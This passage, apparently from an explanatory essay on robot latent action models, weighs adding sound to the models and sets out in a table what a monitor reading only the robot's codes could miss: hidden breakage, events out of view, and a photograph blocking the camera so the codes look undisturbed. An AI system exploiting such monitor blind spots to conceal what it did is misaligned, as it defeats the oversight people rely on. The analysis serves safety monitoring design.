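Sound may be the most practical addition for this example. A crash can be heard from behind a cabinet, it comes within half a second of the push, and a lot of existing video has a soundtrack. Efroni and colleagues allow observations to be sound or touch data as well as images. If the encoder received the soundtrack and the decoder had to predict it, a push with a crash and a push without one could get different codes. This is still a proposal, since none of the latent action models discussed so far uses sound. A crash would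 also suggest that something broke, but not necessarily what, and a glass that lands on a carpet or a pipe that starts to drip might make no useful sound.

### Checking the codes alone

Suppose a person or program monitors a robot by reading its codes, without the video or any other sensor. We assume, generously, that this monitor can interpret the codes reliably.

| What happens | What the codes could show | What they couldn't show |
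|---|---|---|
| A cup in view falls over | The fall, if the bottleneck keeps it | Whether the robot meant to do it |
| A hard push breaks a hidden glass | An unusually fast drawer | That anything broke |
| The camera turns away from a running tap | The turn, and that the tap left the view | Whether the sink overflowed |
| The camera later finds broken glass | That the pieces appeared | When the glass broke, and who broke it |
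| Someone puts a photograph of the room in front of the camera | A brief disturbance as it goes up | Anything that happens behind it |

The checker could do more with a sequence of codes than with one. If broken glass appears ten seconds after a hard push, the push may have broken it, and the checker could flag the push for someone to investigate. It could also flag every stretch in which the camera turned away from something still moving, and have the robot look again. These checks would catch some accidents but also produce false alarms, since most hard pushes break nothing and most objects that come into view were already there.

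A lack of warnings would be weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. If a photograph blocks the camera's view, each new frame matches the last, so the encoder outputs the same codes as it would for an undisturbed room.
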